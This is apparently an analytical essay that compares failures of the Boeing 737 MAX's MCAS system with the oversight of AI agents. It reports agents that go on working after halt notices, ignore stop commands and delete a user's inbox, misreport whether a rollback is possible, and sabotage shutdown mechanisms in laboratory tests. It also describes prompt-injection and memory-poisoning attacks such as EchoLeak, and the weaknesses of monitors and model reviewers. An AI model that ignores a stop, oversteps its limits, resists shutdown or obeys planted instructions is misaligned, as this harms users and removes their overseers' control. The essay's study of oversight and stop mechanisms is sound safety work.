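The colleague's reply was correct for some faults. The aircraft's computers mark a vane's data as invalid and ignore it when a fault damages the vane's electrical circuit, but they accept a wrong angle as valid if the circuit still works. Both crashes began with a wrong angle that the computers accepted.

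### The repair

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, conceded at a hearing in October 2019 that "we made some mistakes on MCAS", and said that using two sensors instead of one was an important part of the fix (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, hearing record, 2020).

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the change compulsory. MCAS now needs readings from both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light, and the airline must repair the fault before the aircraft flies again. The vanes differed by about 21 degrees on flight 610 and by about 59 on flight 302, so the comparison would have disabled MCAS on both. The comparison works without any action from the crew, unlike the AOA DISAGREE alert, which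 only informs them.

Families of the people killed on flight 302 asked the FAA whether the two vanes were truly redundant. The FAA answered that one vane's failure does not impede the other, and that each vane's data reaches each computer by a separate path. Other commenters wanted a third vane, because the system could then outvote a faulty vane and keep working. With two vanes, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which vane is wrong. The FAA refused because the 737 MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS, so it is enough for MCAS to stop when its inputs conflict.

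MCAS can still act on a single vane if the other vane's circuit fails and the computers discard its data. It then uses the remaining vane until the flight ends, and a bird strike on that vane could trigger it. The FAA judged this combination extremely improbable and found in tests that pilots could control the single activation that would follow.

### What takes the place of the vane in an AI system

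MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, while an AI agent may take in hundreds of inputs in a session. The model receives them all as text and has no dependable way to tell who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

| What the agent acts on | How it can be false | An independent source |
|---|---|---|
| A web page or email | A stranger has planted instructions or false facts in it | The sender or an official record, reached another way |
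| A tool result | The tool failed but returned something that looked normal | The file or database itself |
| A stored memory | The fact has changed, or was never true | The user, or a current record |
| A classifier's verdict on the user | The classifier misjudged the person | An identity document |
| The model's assumption about which files or accounts it is using | It has confused a test copy with the live system | The account or server name, read from the system |

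In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in which the false input was an email. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's messages and files. In the researchers' demonstration, an outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's filter for such attacks would miss them. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, its search step retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions and wrote confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the text to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

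In July 2025 Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, destroyed a user's files after he asked it to move them into a new folder. According to the user's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file instead. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. Checking that the folder existed before moving the files would have prevented the loss.

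An AI assistant with memory can carry a false input into later conversations. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger hid text in a document and asked Google's Gemini assistant to summarize it. The hidden text was an instruction to save certain claims about the user once the user replied with a word such as "yes". Rehberger typed such a word in the ordinary course of the chat, and Gemini recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Gemini could use these claims in later conversations. It showed a notice when it saved them, so an attentive user could have deleted them.

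A classifier can also change a product for a user who has done nothing wrong. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating from account behaviour whether ChatGPT users were under 18, and giving a restricted version to those it judged to be minors. Adults the system misjudges can prove their age with a selfie, but this independent check comes after the restriction, and the user has to carry it out.

Software can catch malformed inputs much more easily than believable false ones, such as those from the 737's vanes. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that examines an agent's records without calling a model. It takes about 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds of model time. But when the researchers corrupted 374 tool calls and kept them validly formed, the monitor's first layer of checks raised an alarm on 3.2% of them and on 3.5% of the same tasks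 without corruption, so it could not detect the corruption.

### Why a second model is a weaker check than a second vane

Companies often have a second model review what the first one proposes. This resembles checking one of the 737's angle-of-attack vanes against the other, but two language models are less independent than the vanes, which fail separately, for example when a bird hits one of them. The models have usually learned from much of the same text, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes.

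Correlation between two checkers' errors can make it more likely that both are wrong at once. Suppose each checker errs with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always err together. The probability that both err is *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the probability for unrelated errors, and the second is the covariance of the errors, which equals *r* times the variance of a single checker's errors.

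If two checkers each err 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both err in 0.25% of cases, or once in 400, and the second catches 95% of the first one's errors. If the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5, both err in about 2.6% of cases (0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475), or once in 38, and the second catches fewer than half of the first one's errors.

Several recent studies measure how often models fail together, though most report something other than this *r*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate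 models, even when they came from different companies. A model used to grade others scored weaker models too high, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement, with models that missed a question picking the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A vote among models therefore cannot be relied on to overrule a faulty model the way a third vane would help overrule a faulty vane.

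*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts of 568 events. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These figures can't be put directly into the formula, because they measure how far a forecast missed, not whether a verdict was right. An unexpected outcome also makes forecasters of the same event miss in the same direction, which raises the correlation.

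Other evidence is more favourable to model reviewers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on judging whether agents' work met a list of requirements. The models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. That may be close to chance if each judge errs often, since two independent checkers that were each wrong on 30% of items would share about 18% of their combined errors. Part of the difference is probably that a multiple-choice question offers only a few tempting wrong answers, while a long piece of work can be misjudged in many ways.

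How well a second model works as a check also depends on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined four pairs of models on graduate-level science questions. Among the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% for one pair to 46.5% for another. A company that wants a second model as a check should therefore measure how much that model's errors overlap with the first model's, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends, and not assume that a different brand is enough.

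Even two models with unrelated errors are a poor check on each other if both look at the same evidence. The second vane takes its own measurement of the air, but a reviewing model often reads the first model's account of what it did, or the same forged email. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a benchmark case in which an agent had ranked some items wrongly. The reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared the ranking with the agent's own record of its run, found that they matched, and passed the work with a score of 0.9998. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did not make that mistake. But on a database repair task, both models approved an answer after checking it against the database the agent had repaired.

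### Independent checks and what they cost

An independent check gets its information from a source the model has not written to or described. For software agents, the nearest thing to a second vane is ordinary code that reads the state of the system, such as whether a folder exists or which account is logged in. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested similar fixed checks, with no model involved, on an agent built on a small open model. The agent failed in 110 of 120 runs, and the checks caught all 110 failures with no false alarms in the other ten, though ten runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare. When a tool was broken, retrying returned the same broken result, so the most useful response was to end the run early. The repaired MCAS similarly shuts off when its two vanes disagree.

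These checks take little computing time but a lot of engineering, because somebody has to decide what each one should cover. Models can write them, with mixed results. One task in *VerifierBench* (2026) was to change a user's stored location. The check that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for it accepted 12 of 18 wrong results. It confirmed the new location but did not adequately check that the name and email address were unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol's check rejected all six correct results because it could not read the profile's format. Reading the live system also requires access that a company may not want to grant, or may not have when the agent works on somebody else's website.

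Asking a model whether it can check something is not a substitute for testing whether it can. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined this with 73 rules from a working credit agent, and every model tended to overstate what it could verify. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper concludes that a checker's limits must be "established by execution, not by asking again". For example, after Replit's agent destroyed a user's records in 2025, it said that the database could not be rolled back, but the rollback worked when the user tried it.

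In a dry run, a tool lists the changes it would make without carrying them out. This suits deletions and bulk edits, where a list of 4,000 files is an obvious sign that something is wrong. A dry run roughly doubles the number of steps, and the system may change before the real run. Many tools have no dry-run mode. An email or a web form can only be previewed, and a preview does not show whether the address belongs to the right person or the site is genuine.

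Confirmation by a person is the most flexible check, since the person may know things that aren't in any file the agent can read. It is also the slowest, and if an agent asks about every action, its user will soon start approving them all. Companies can instead have agents ask only before actions that can't be undone. The person needs to see the actual command, recipient or account name, because the agent's summary of its own action would repeat any mistake behind it. Most agents can safely wait for an answer, because leaving an email unsent or a file undeleted usually does no harm, just as the 737 MAX can fly without MCAS.

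## Automation that resumes after a person overrides it

Comparing the two vanes would have kept MCAS from switching on during either fatal flight. Because of a separate design flaw, the crews' own corrections reset MCAS, and it started again.

### The reset rule

While a faulty vane kept reporting a high angle, MCAS repeated the same cycle:

1. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds.
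2. The pilot pressed the trim switch on the control wheel. This stopped MCAS if it was still moving the tail, and began to bring the nose back up.
3. The pilot released the switch, and MCAS waited five seconds.
4. If the angle-of-attack reading was still above the threshold, MCAS began a new input of up to 2.5 degrees.

The software did not limit how many times MCAS could activate. The FAA (2020), in its review of the repaired aircraft, traced the repetition to the release of the trim switch, because a press of any length reset MCAS. A pilot who never touched the switch would have faced only one input. Crews who sensibly trimmed against MCAS triggered another input each time.

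Boeing had assumed that pilots who trimmed would return fully to neutral, so each new MCAS input would start from a balanced aircraft. But MCAS moved the stabilizer by a set amount from wherever it was, so if a crew reversed only part of one input, the next began with the aircraft already out of trim.

According to preliminary data quoted in *DOWNFALL*, a thread on an airline pilots' forum, the stabilizer of flight 302 was at 0.4 units after the second MCAS input, where zero is full nose-down. The captain then trimmed nose-up for nine seconds and brought it to 2.3, a rate of about 0.2 units a second. At that rate, a pilot needs more than ten seconds to undo a full input of 2.5 units. If the pilot trims for *t* seconds after every input, the stabilizer moves a net 2.5 − 0.2*t* units nose-down per cycle. The table applies this to an aircraft that starts at 4.6 units, as flight 302 did.

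| Pilot's nose-up trim after each input | Units regained | Net loss per cycle | Input that reaches full nose-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2nd |
| 6 seconds | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3rd |
| 10 seconds | 2.0 | 0.5 | 6th |
| 12.5 seconds | 2.5 | 0 | Never |

The calculation assumes that every MCAS input runs to its full length at low speed. The captain of flight 610 did better than the table suggests because he cut many of the inputs short by pressing the switch early. He still had to trim for about a third longer than MCAS had. In the last minute of that flight, MCAS trimmed for 23 seconds and the first officer for seven.

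On flight 302, the first full MCAS input was enough to stop the climb and put the aircraft into a slight descent, according to Fear of Landing's *What happened on Ethiopian flight 302*.

### Why pulling back on the column did not work

Pulling back on the column did not interrupt MCAS, although it would interrupt other nose-down trim. Boeing made this exception by changing the switches connected to the first officer's column. As soon as MCAS finished an input, pulling back could interrupt nose-down trim again.

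Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an aviation blog post, quotes a review by an international panel of aviation authorities. According to the review, moving the column was enough to stop a runaway stabilizer on every earlier Boeing airliner. On the MAX, a pilot facing an MCAS fault also had to use the electric trim within the same three seconds. MCAS moves the stabilizer about 0.8 degrees in that time, a third of a full input.

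The column still stopped other kinds of unwanted trim on the MAX, so a pilot could have tested the familiar response in training, found that it worked, and had no reason to suspect an exception.

### The repair

Boeing's first attempts to repair MCAS focused on the rules for activation and reset. In the version the FAA approved in November 2020, MCAS issues only one nose-down command each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. It cannot issue another until the reading has fallen well below the threshold and risen past it again, so a vane stuck high can cause at most one command. Using the trim switch no longer resets MCAS, and Boeing removed the five-second wait.

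The repaired MCAS can still resume after a pilot overrides it. If the pilot presses the trim switch during a command, MCAS pauses. When the pilot lets go, it may continue if the angle of attack is still high and increasing. Its movements during one event cannot add up to more than the original command, so if it has already moved the stabilizer 1.5 degrees out of 2.5, it can move it only one more degree. Once the angle falls, MCAS removes only the trim it has added since the pilot last used the switch, which leaves the pilot's own setting in place.

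The revised software also disables MCAS if the stabilizer moves too far from a reference position, so that the elevators always have enough movement left for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone. The original version had no such limit, and on both fatal flights the stabilizer moved beyond what the pilots could counter by pulling back on the column.

An independent board of specialists reviewed the new design and found it compliant and safe, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). The board also wanted extra training on the trim system for pilots of every 737 model, including older models without MCAS.

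The repair therefore still allowed MCAS to resume after an override, but limited its total effect to what a pilot could overcome without any special procedure.

### The OpenClaw inbox

AI agents have nothing like MCAS's five-second timer, but people have still had trouble stopping them. A stop command may never reach the model, the model may receive it and keep working, or the product may comply and later turn the feature back on.

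A case from February 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a stop command has reached the model. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent running in the OpenClaw harness to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, but on her much larger real inbox it started deleting messages. She told it to stop several times from her phone, with no effect, and had to run to the computer hosting the agent to shut it down.

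Yue suspected that the agent had lost her instruction when the harness compressed its context. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary (compaction). If the summary leaves out "do nothing until I approve", the model continues without that instruction. A large inbox fills the context much faster than a small one, which would explain why the test had gone well.

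Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but it doesn't explain well why the agent continued. Yue's stop messages were new, so they should not have been in the part that the harness summarized. Either the harness held them back until the agent finished its current run, or the model received them and continued anyway. It is unclear from her public account which happened. The agent later told her that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, but this is weak evidence, because a model composes such an answer from whatever text it has, including the user's complaint.

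A developer needs to know whether the harness held the messages back or the model read them and continued, because delivering the messages immediately would fix only the first problem.

### Testing whether agents obey a halt

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested these two possibilities separately. The agents had to log in to a server, check its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and write a summary. After its first or second command, each agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. In half of these runs the notice appeared at the end of the command's output, where a server could put it, and in the other half it arrived as a message in the conversation.

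This part of the study used only two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and neither stopped in any of the 40 runs. After the halt notice, they issued about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. All 20 agents that got the notice as a message mentioned it afterwards, but none of the 20 that got it in their command output did. The agents that mentioned it typically finished the job and wrote the summary before noting that someone had asked them to stop.

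Both models date from 2024, and the result does not hold for every model. Munirathinam repeated the command-output version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. Another test, on a simulated task, covered six models, including the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. The agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models together stopped in only 8 of 100. The test included none of the models that OpenAI and Google released in 2026, so its results may not apply to them.

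Agents were more cooperative when the notice came before they had started. Munirathinam had a server tell them on arrival that it did not allow automated access. Of the four models that reliably took in the notice, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o in 75% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. Yet GPT-4o-mini never agreed to stop midway, which Munirathinam attributes to the pull of an unfinished task. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more likely to stop midway than to decline to start, so a company cannot assume that a model that does one will do the other. In laboratory tests, some models have sabotaged the mechanism that was about to shut them down so that they could finish a task.

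An agent can be right to ignore a halt notice in its command output. An attacker may have written the text that comes from a server, an email or a web page, as in the EchoLeak demonstration, and developers train models to distrust instructions that arrive this way. A genuine halt notice in the same place looks the same as a forged one, so an agent that obeyed every such notice would let anyone who could plant one stop it.

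The opposite failure, in which an agent obeys a stop instruction from the wrong person, has also occurred. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, recounts a case in which a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A reliable stop mechanism therefore has to verify who is asking, which it cannot do from the wording of a message.

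### Features that switch themselves back on

Some products later reverse a setting the user chose. In early 2025, iPhone owners who had turned off Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, reported that the iOS 18.3.2 update had turned it on again. In April 2025, a programmer reported that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had enabled itself in every open window of his editor. He normally enabled it only for selected projects, because others contained clients' private code. Around the same time, a Windows user reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had come back after he disabled it through an administrator's policy setting.

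These are users' reports, and none shows that a company meant to overrule anyone. Updates often rewrite settings, and a bug can do the same. Whatever the cause, a person who has turned a feature off stops watching for it, so it can run for some time before anyone notices. The programmer worried that the assistant might already have sent confidential code to an outside company.

An AI feature that resumes after a person overrides it resembles MCAS in that it undoes the person's decision without asking. MCAS resumed after five seconds and moved the aircraft, while an AI feature may resume after weeks and usually offers suggestions that a person can ignore. The pilots always felt the effect of MCAS, even when they did not know its cause, but a resumed AI feature may have no effect that the user can notice.

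Agents can also restart without anyone changing a setting. Many run on a schedule, so tomorrow's run may start even if the user stops tonight's. Perez notes that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them. An agent that checks email every hour and misreads the same message every time would come closer to the MCAS cycle than any of the product cases above. The user would correct it, but the schedule would start it again with the same false input.

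The MCAS repair suggests that when a user stops one run, such an agent should also suspend later runs that depend on the same input until the input changes or the user starts the agent again. A feature that a person turns off in settings should stay off until that person turns it back on.

### Stopping an agent from outside the model

Perez argues that no instruction can guarantee that a model will stop, because the instruction is "only another consideration the model weighs". But whatever the model writes, people can control the software that carries out its commands by ending the software's process, revoking its passwords or cutting its connection. Yue did this when she shut the agent down at the computer. The 737's cutout switches worked similarly, by cutting power to the motor.

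The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors, takes the same position. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility among ten principles. They define it to mean that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls for doing so. They advise developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. They also cite a Singapore government case study on OpenClaw, which recommends running kill switches on a separate system that the agent cannot alter. Yue is among the report's contributors.

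In Munirathinam's six-model test, a small program in the harness read every tool result and ended the loop as soon as it found the halt notice. All 120 runs with the notice stopped with no further actions, compared with 23% when the model decided whether to stop. The program stopped none of the 60 runs without a notice. The result provides little information about the models, since the program does not consult them, but it shows that this kind of stop is easy to build and works with very different models.

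A 737 MAX pilot had one motor to disconnect, but an outside stop on an AI agent halts only the software it surrounds. If the agent has started a program on another machine or passed work to a second agent, that program or agent keeps running after the first agent's loop ends. Perez writes that the developer, the company using the agent and the owner of the servers can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it.

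A stop control also helps only if someone uses it. Perez analyzed 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm and found that in roughly 80% nobody and nothing stopped the system. Among incidents where a stop would have been possible, those involving agents and physical systems mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while those involving harms such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked the legal authority. The percentages are approximate because two language models from rival companies classified the incidents, and models can share errors. The split is still plausible, because a platform can usually remove a deepfake if someone has the right to order it, while an agent with no stop control will keep working whoever gives the order.

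### The cost of stopping halfway

An outside stop can interrupt an agent between two steps that need to be completed together. Suppose an agent is moving a customer database and has deleted the old copy of some records before writing the new one. Ending its process at that moment loses records that another second of running would have saved.

The 737's cutout switches had a related weakness, since they disabled the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. Revoking an agent's passwords prevents further damage but also keeps the agent from undoing what it has done, so whoever stops it needs separate access to repair the damage.

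Perez points out that abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release of gas or heat that operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. Safety standards for machinery distinguish between cutting the power at once and first bringing the machine to a controlled stop. Munirathinam's halt notice similarly lets an agent take the smallest step that leaves things in a safe state before it stops. But choosing that step relies on the model's judgment, and an outside stop is meant to work without it.

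Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the harm. IBM researchers have proposed increasingly strict responses: slowing an agent's tool calls, then isolating sensitive resources, and finally using a kill switch. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions into bundles that software can reverse as a unit. In the database example, the harness could then undo the whole move and leave the old copy intact. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in would be responsible for undoing its effects as well as stopping it.

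The right kind of stop depends on the task. Deleting messages from an inbox is a series of separate acts, so stopping the agent at any point only leaves the cleanup unfinished, and the user should be able to stop it instantly from a phone. Moving a database needs a stop that first completes or reverses the step in progress. Developers can work out which kind each tool needs before the agent runs, when there is no time pressure.

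## How fast people were assumed to respond, and how fast they do

A stop control limits damage only if someone uses it soon enough. Boeing assumed that pilots would counter a false MCAS activation almost immediately, so it gave MCAS less protection than a more cautious assumption would have required.

### How certification ranks failures

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to work out what would happen if each system failed. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function can go wrong, such as stopping when the aircraft needs it or running when it should not. They assign each failure to one of four classes, from minor to catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be and which procedures and training crews need.

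| Class | Typical effect | How often it may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | More often than a major failure |
| Major | Less control, less backup or a noticeably heavier workload | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious harm to a few people | Once in ten million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

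The effect of many failures depends on how the crew responds. A stabilizer that runs nose-down causes a brief disturbance if the pilot trims against it within seconds, but can destroy the aircraft otherwise. The NTSB found that Boeing's "major" hazard rating covered even an MCAS activation that moved the stabilizer to the software's limit. In effect, the design relied on the pilot's quick reaction instead of a second angle-of-attack vane.

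### Boeing's four assumptions

Boeing told the NTSB which assumptions about pilots it had used. Neither accident flight bore them out.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognize an unwanted input and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure | Pulling back on the column did not interrupt MCAS, and the crew of flight 610 never identified a runaway stabilizer |
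| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The pilots of flight 302 pulled with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes |
| Pilots act immediately to relieve the extra force, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration | The captain of flight 302 first trimmed for two seconds when about ten were needed |
| Pilots carry out the procedure they have memorized for the failure | The crew of flight 610 never began it, and the crew of flight 302 began it but later restored power to the trim motor |

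Boeing's assumptions were the same for all its models and consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. In the FAA's flight test guide, heavy control forces counted as brief because the pilot was assumed to trim them away at once. Assessors who followed the guide therefore had no reason to consider a crew pulling hard for minutes.

Boeing checked its rating in simulator tests that moved the stabilizer but did not include the false sensor reading that would set off the stick shaker and other alerts. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop, all of which pointed to the stabilizer. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also left out the other alerts.

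Boeing explained that it had been testing how pilots respond to unwanted MCAS activation, whatever the cause. But the cause determines what else the crew sees and hears. The NTSB cited research showing that several competing alerts can narrow a pilot's attention and delay the right response, or lead the pilot to deal with the wrong problem first. On flight 610, the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, a reasonable choice given the alerts.

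### Four seconds and ten seconds

Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a runaway caused by MCAS within four seconds. The number comes from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognize a fault and up to three more to react. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), traces how the number became a design assumption. The international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the MAX found that manufacturers were using the test-flight times as if they described how quickly airline pilots react. An airline pilot on an ordinary flight doesn't expect a fault, and so lacks a test pilot's advance knowledge of which fault is coming and what to do about it.

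The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's times, and several studies contradicted them. In FAA research, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance gives, even for events the pilots expected.

Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes Boeing emails from November 2012 that the House committee made public. In an early simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". One employee asked whether pilots trained on the system would react quickly enough. A colleague who had reacted faster in the simulator replied that the question needed more analysis.

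The difference mattered for certification, because some failures are classed as catastrophic, and need specific design safeguards, if pilots take ten seconds or more to counter them. Boeing assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Several employees knew about the slow trial, but none told the FAA, and no specific FAA rule required them to.

The version of MCAS that airlines received moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who reacted after four seconds faced about 1.1 degrees of unwanted movement, and one who reacted after ten seconds faced the full 2.5 degrees. On flight 302 the captain first pressed the trim switch about 12 seconds after MCAS started.

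### The FAA's estimate after Lion Air

After the first crash, the FAA had to decide whether the MAX could keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Polek (2019) reports in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* that US authorities expected 99 of 100 crews to react successfully within ten seconds, but the FAA still projected up to 15 more crashes if MCAS wasn't fixed. These figures are consistent because one failure in 100 gives 15 crashes per 1,500 false activations, and a large fleet flying for decades could produce that many.

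The assumption that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault looked doubtful even before Flight 302, because one of the two crews known to have met it had crashed. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of two crews would fail is about 2%. After Flight 302 crashed, two of three crews had failed, which would happen about three times in 10,000 at that rate. These crews were not a random sample, because the FAA learned of the fault through a crash, but the evidence still suggested a failure rate well above 1%.

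Boeing and the FAA agreed that MCAS needed changes but decided that the emergency directive of November 2018 was enough in the meantime. The directive repeated the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, so it depended on pilots recognizing the problem quickly, which the crew of flight 610 had not done. In January 2019 an FAA office began reviewing how the agency had certified MCAS. According to the House committee, the office found in its draft that Boeing had complied with every requirement but implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty. Managers were still reviewing the draft when flight 302 crashed, and the FAA never finished it.

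### What the investigators asked for

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to redo any 737 MAX assessment that relied on immediate pilot action, this time accounting for every alert that a fault could set off. It wanted the makers of other US-certified airliners to do the same, and the FAA to tell other countries' regulators about the problem. It also asked for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. The last two recommendations concerned cockpit systems that would show a crew which action matters most when many alerts go off together.

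In 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which bars the FAA from approving a new airliner design unless the maker has allowed for realistic pilot response times, based on tests or other technical evidence. The ban takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations that follow from an expert review. The act also required the FAA to have airline pilots with different levels of experience help evaluate new aircraft types.

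The FAA published draft guidance on safety assessments in December 2022, intended to match European practice, and finalized a revised rule on them in August 2024. GAMA's working group noted in 2023 that manufacturers still had no guidance on how to test the assumptions they make about crews in hazard assessments. It recommended measuring the response times of representative pilots in realistic conditions, including surprise.

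### How people supervise AI agents

Makers of AI agents have often similarly assumed that a person will read a request, refuse a bad one, or notice trouble and interrupt. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

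Anthropic studied how people supervise Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same research, puts the share above 40% for people who have used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is a stretch of work the agent does before handing back control.) Anthropic noted, in a text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the shift may only reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste.

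Experienced users therefore seem to check fewer actions and step in when something looks wrong. This is a sensible way to catch slow mistakes, but it depends on somebody watching. A person might well watch the median turn, which lasts 45 seconds. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. Plans are written in ordinary language that users can judge,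 while shell commands are often hard to read and tend to arrive when the user is thinking about something else.

Prompts can also leave out what users need to know to review an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the agent had permission to act without asking, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a prompt to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

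Asking people to set rules in advance helps less than one might expect. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for types of consequences, such as sharing private data. Each rule could allow the consequence, forbid it or have the agent ask each time. Only 26 of the 140 rules allowed or forbade something outright, and the other 114 had the agent ask. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and still ran, users had approved 133 when asked. Forbidding the sharing of private data would have blocked every overreach of that kind without blocking anything the tasks required. People knew roughly what they cared about, but they mostly put off the decision until the agent asked, when they were more likely to say yes.

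Reading each request carefully has limits too. An agent may ask to read a customer list, create a file, and then upload it. Each step may be acceptable on its own, even though together they send customer data outside the company, which the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concludes that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal such a combination. Refusing requests may not be enough either. One software developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several, but the agent then tried another approach, and the developer could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

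### How often reviewers catch a dangerous command

Anthropic also tested reviewers by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

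Anthropic used the same commands to test auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of them. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed.

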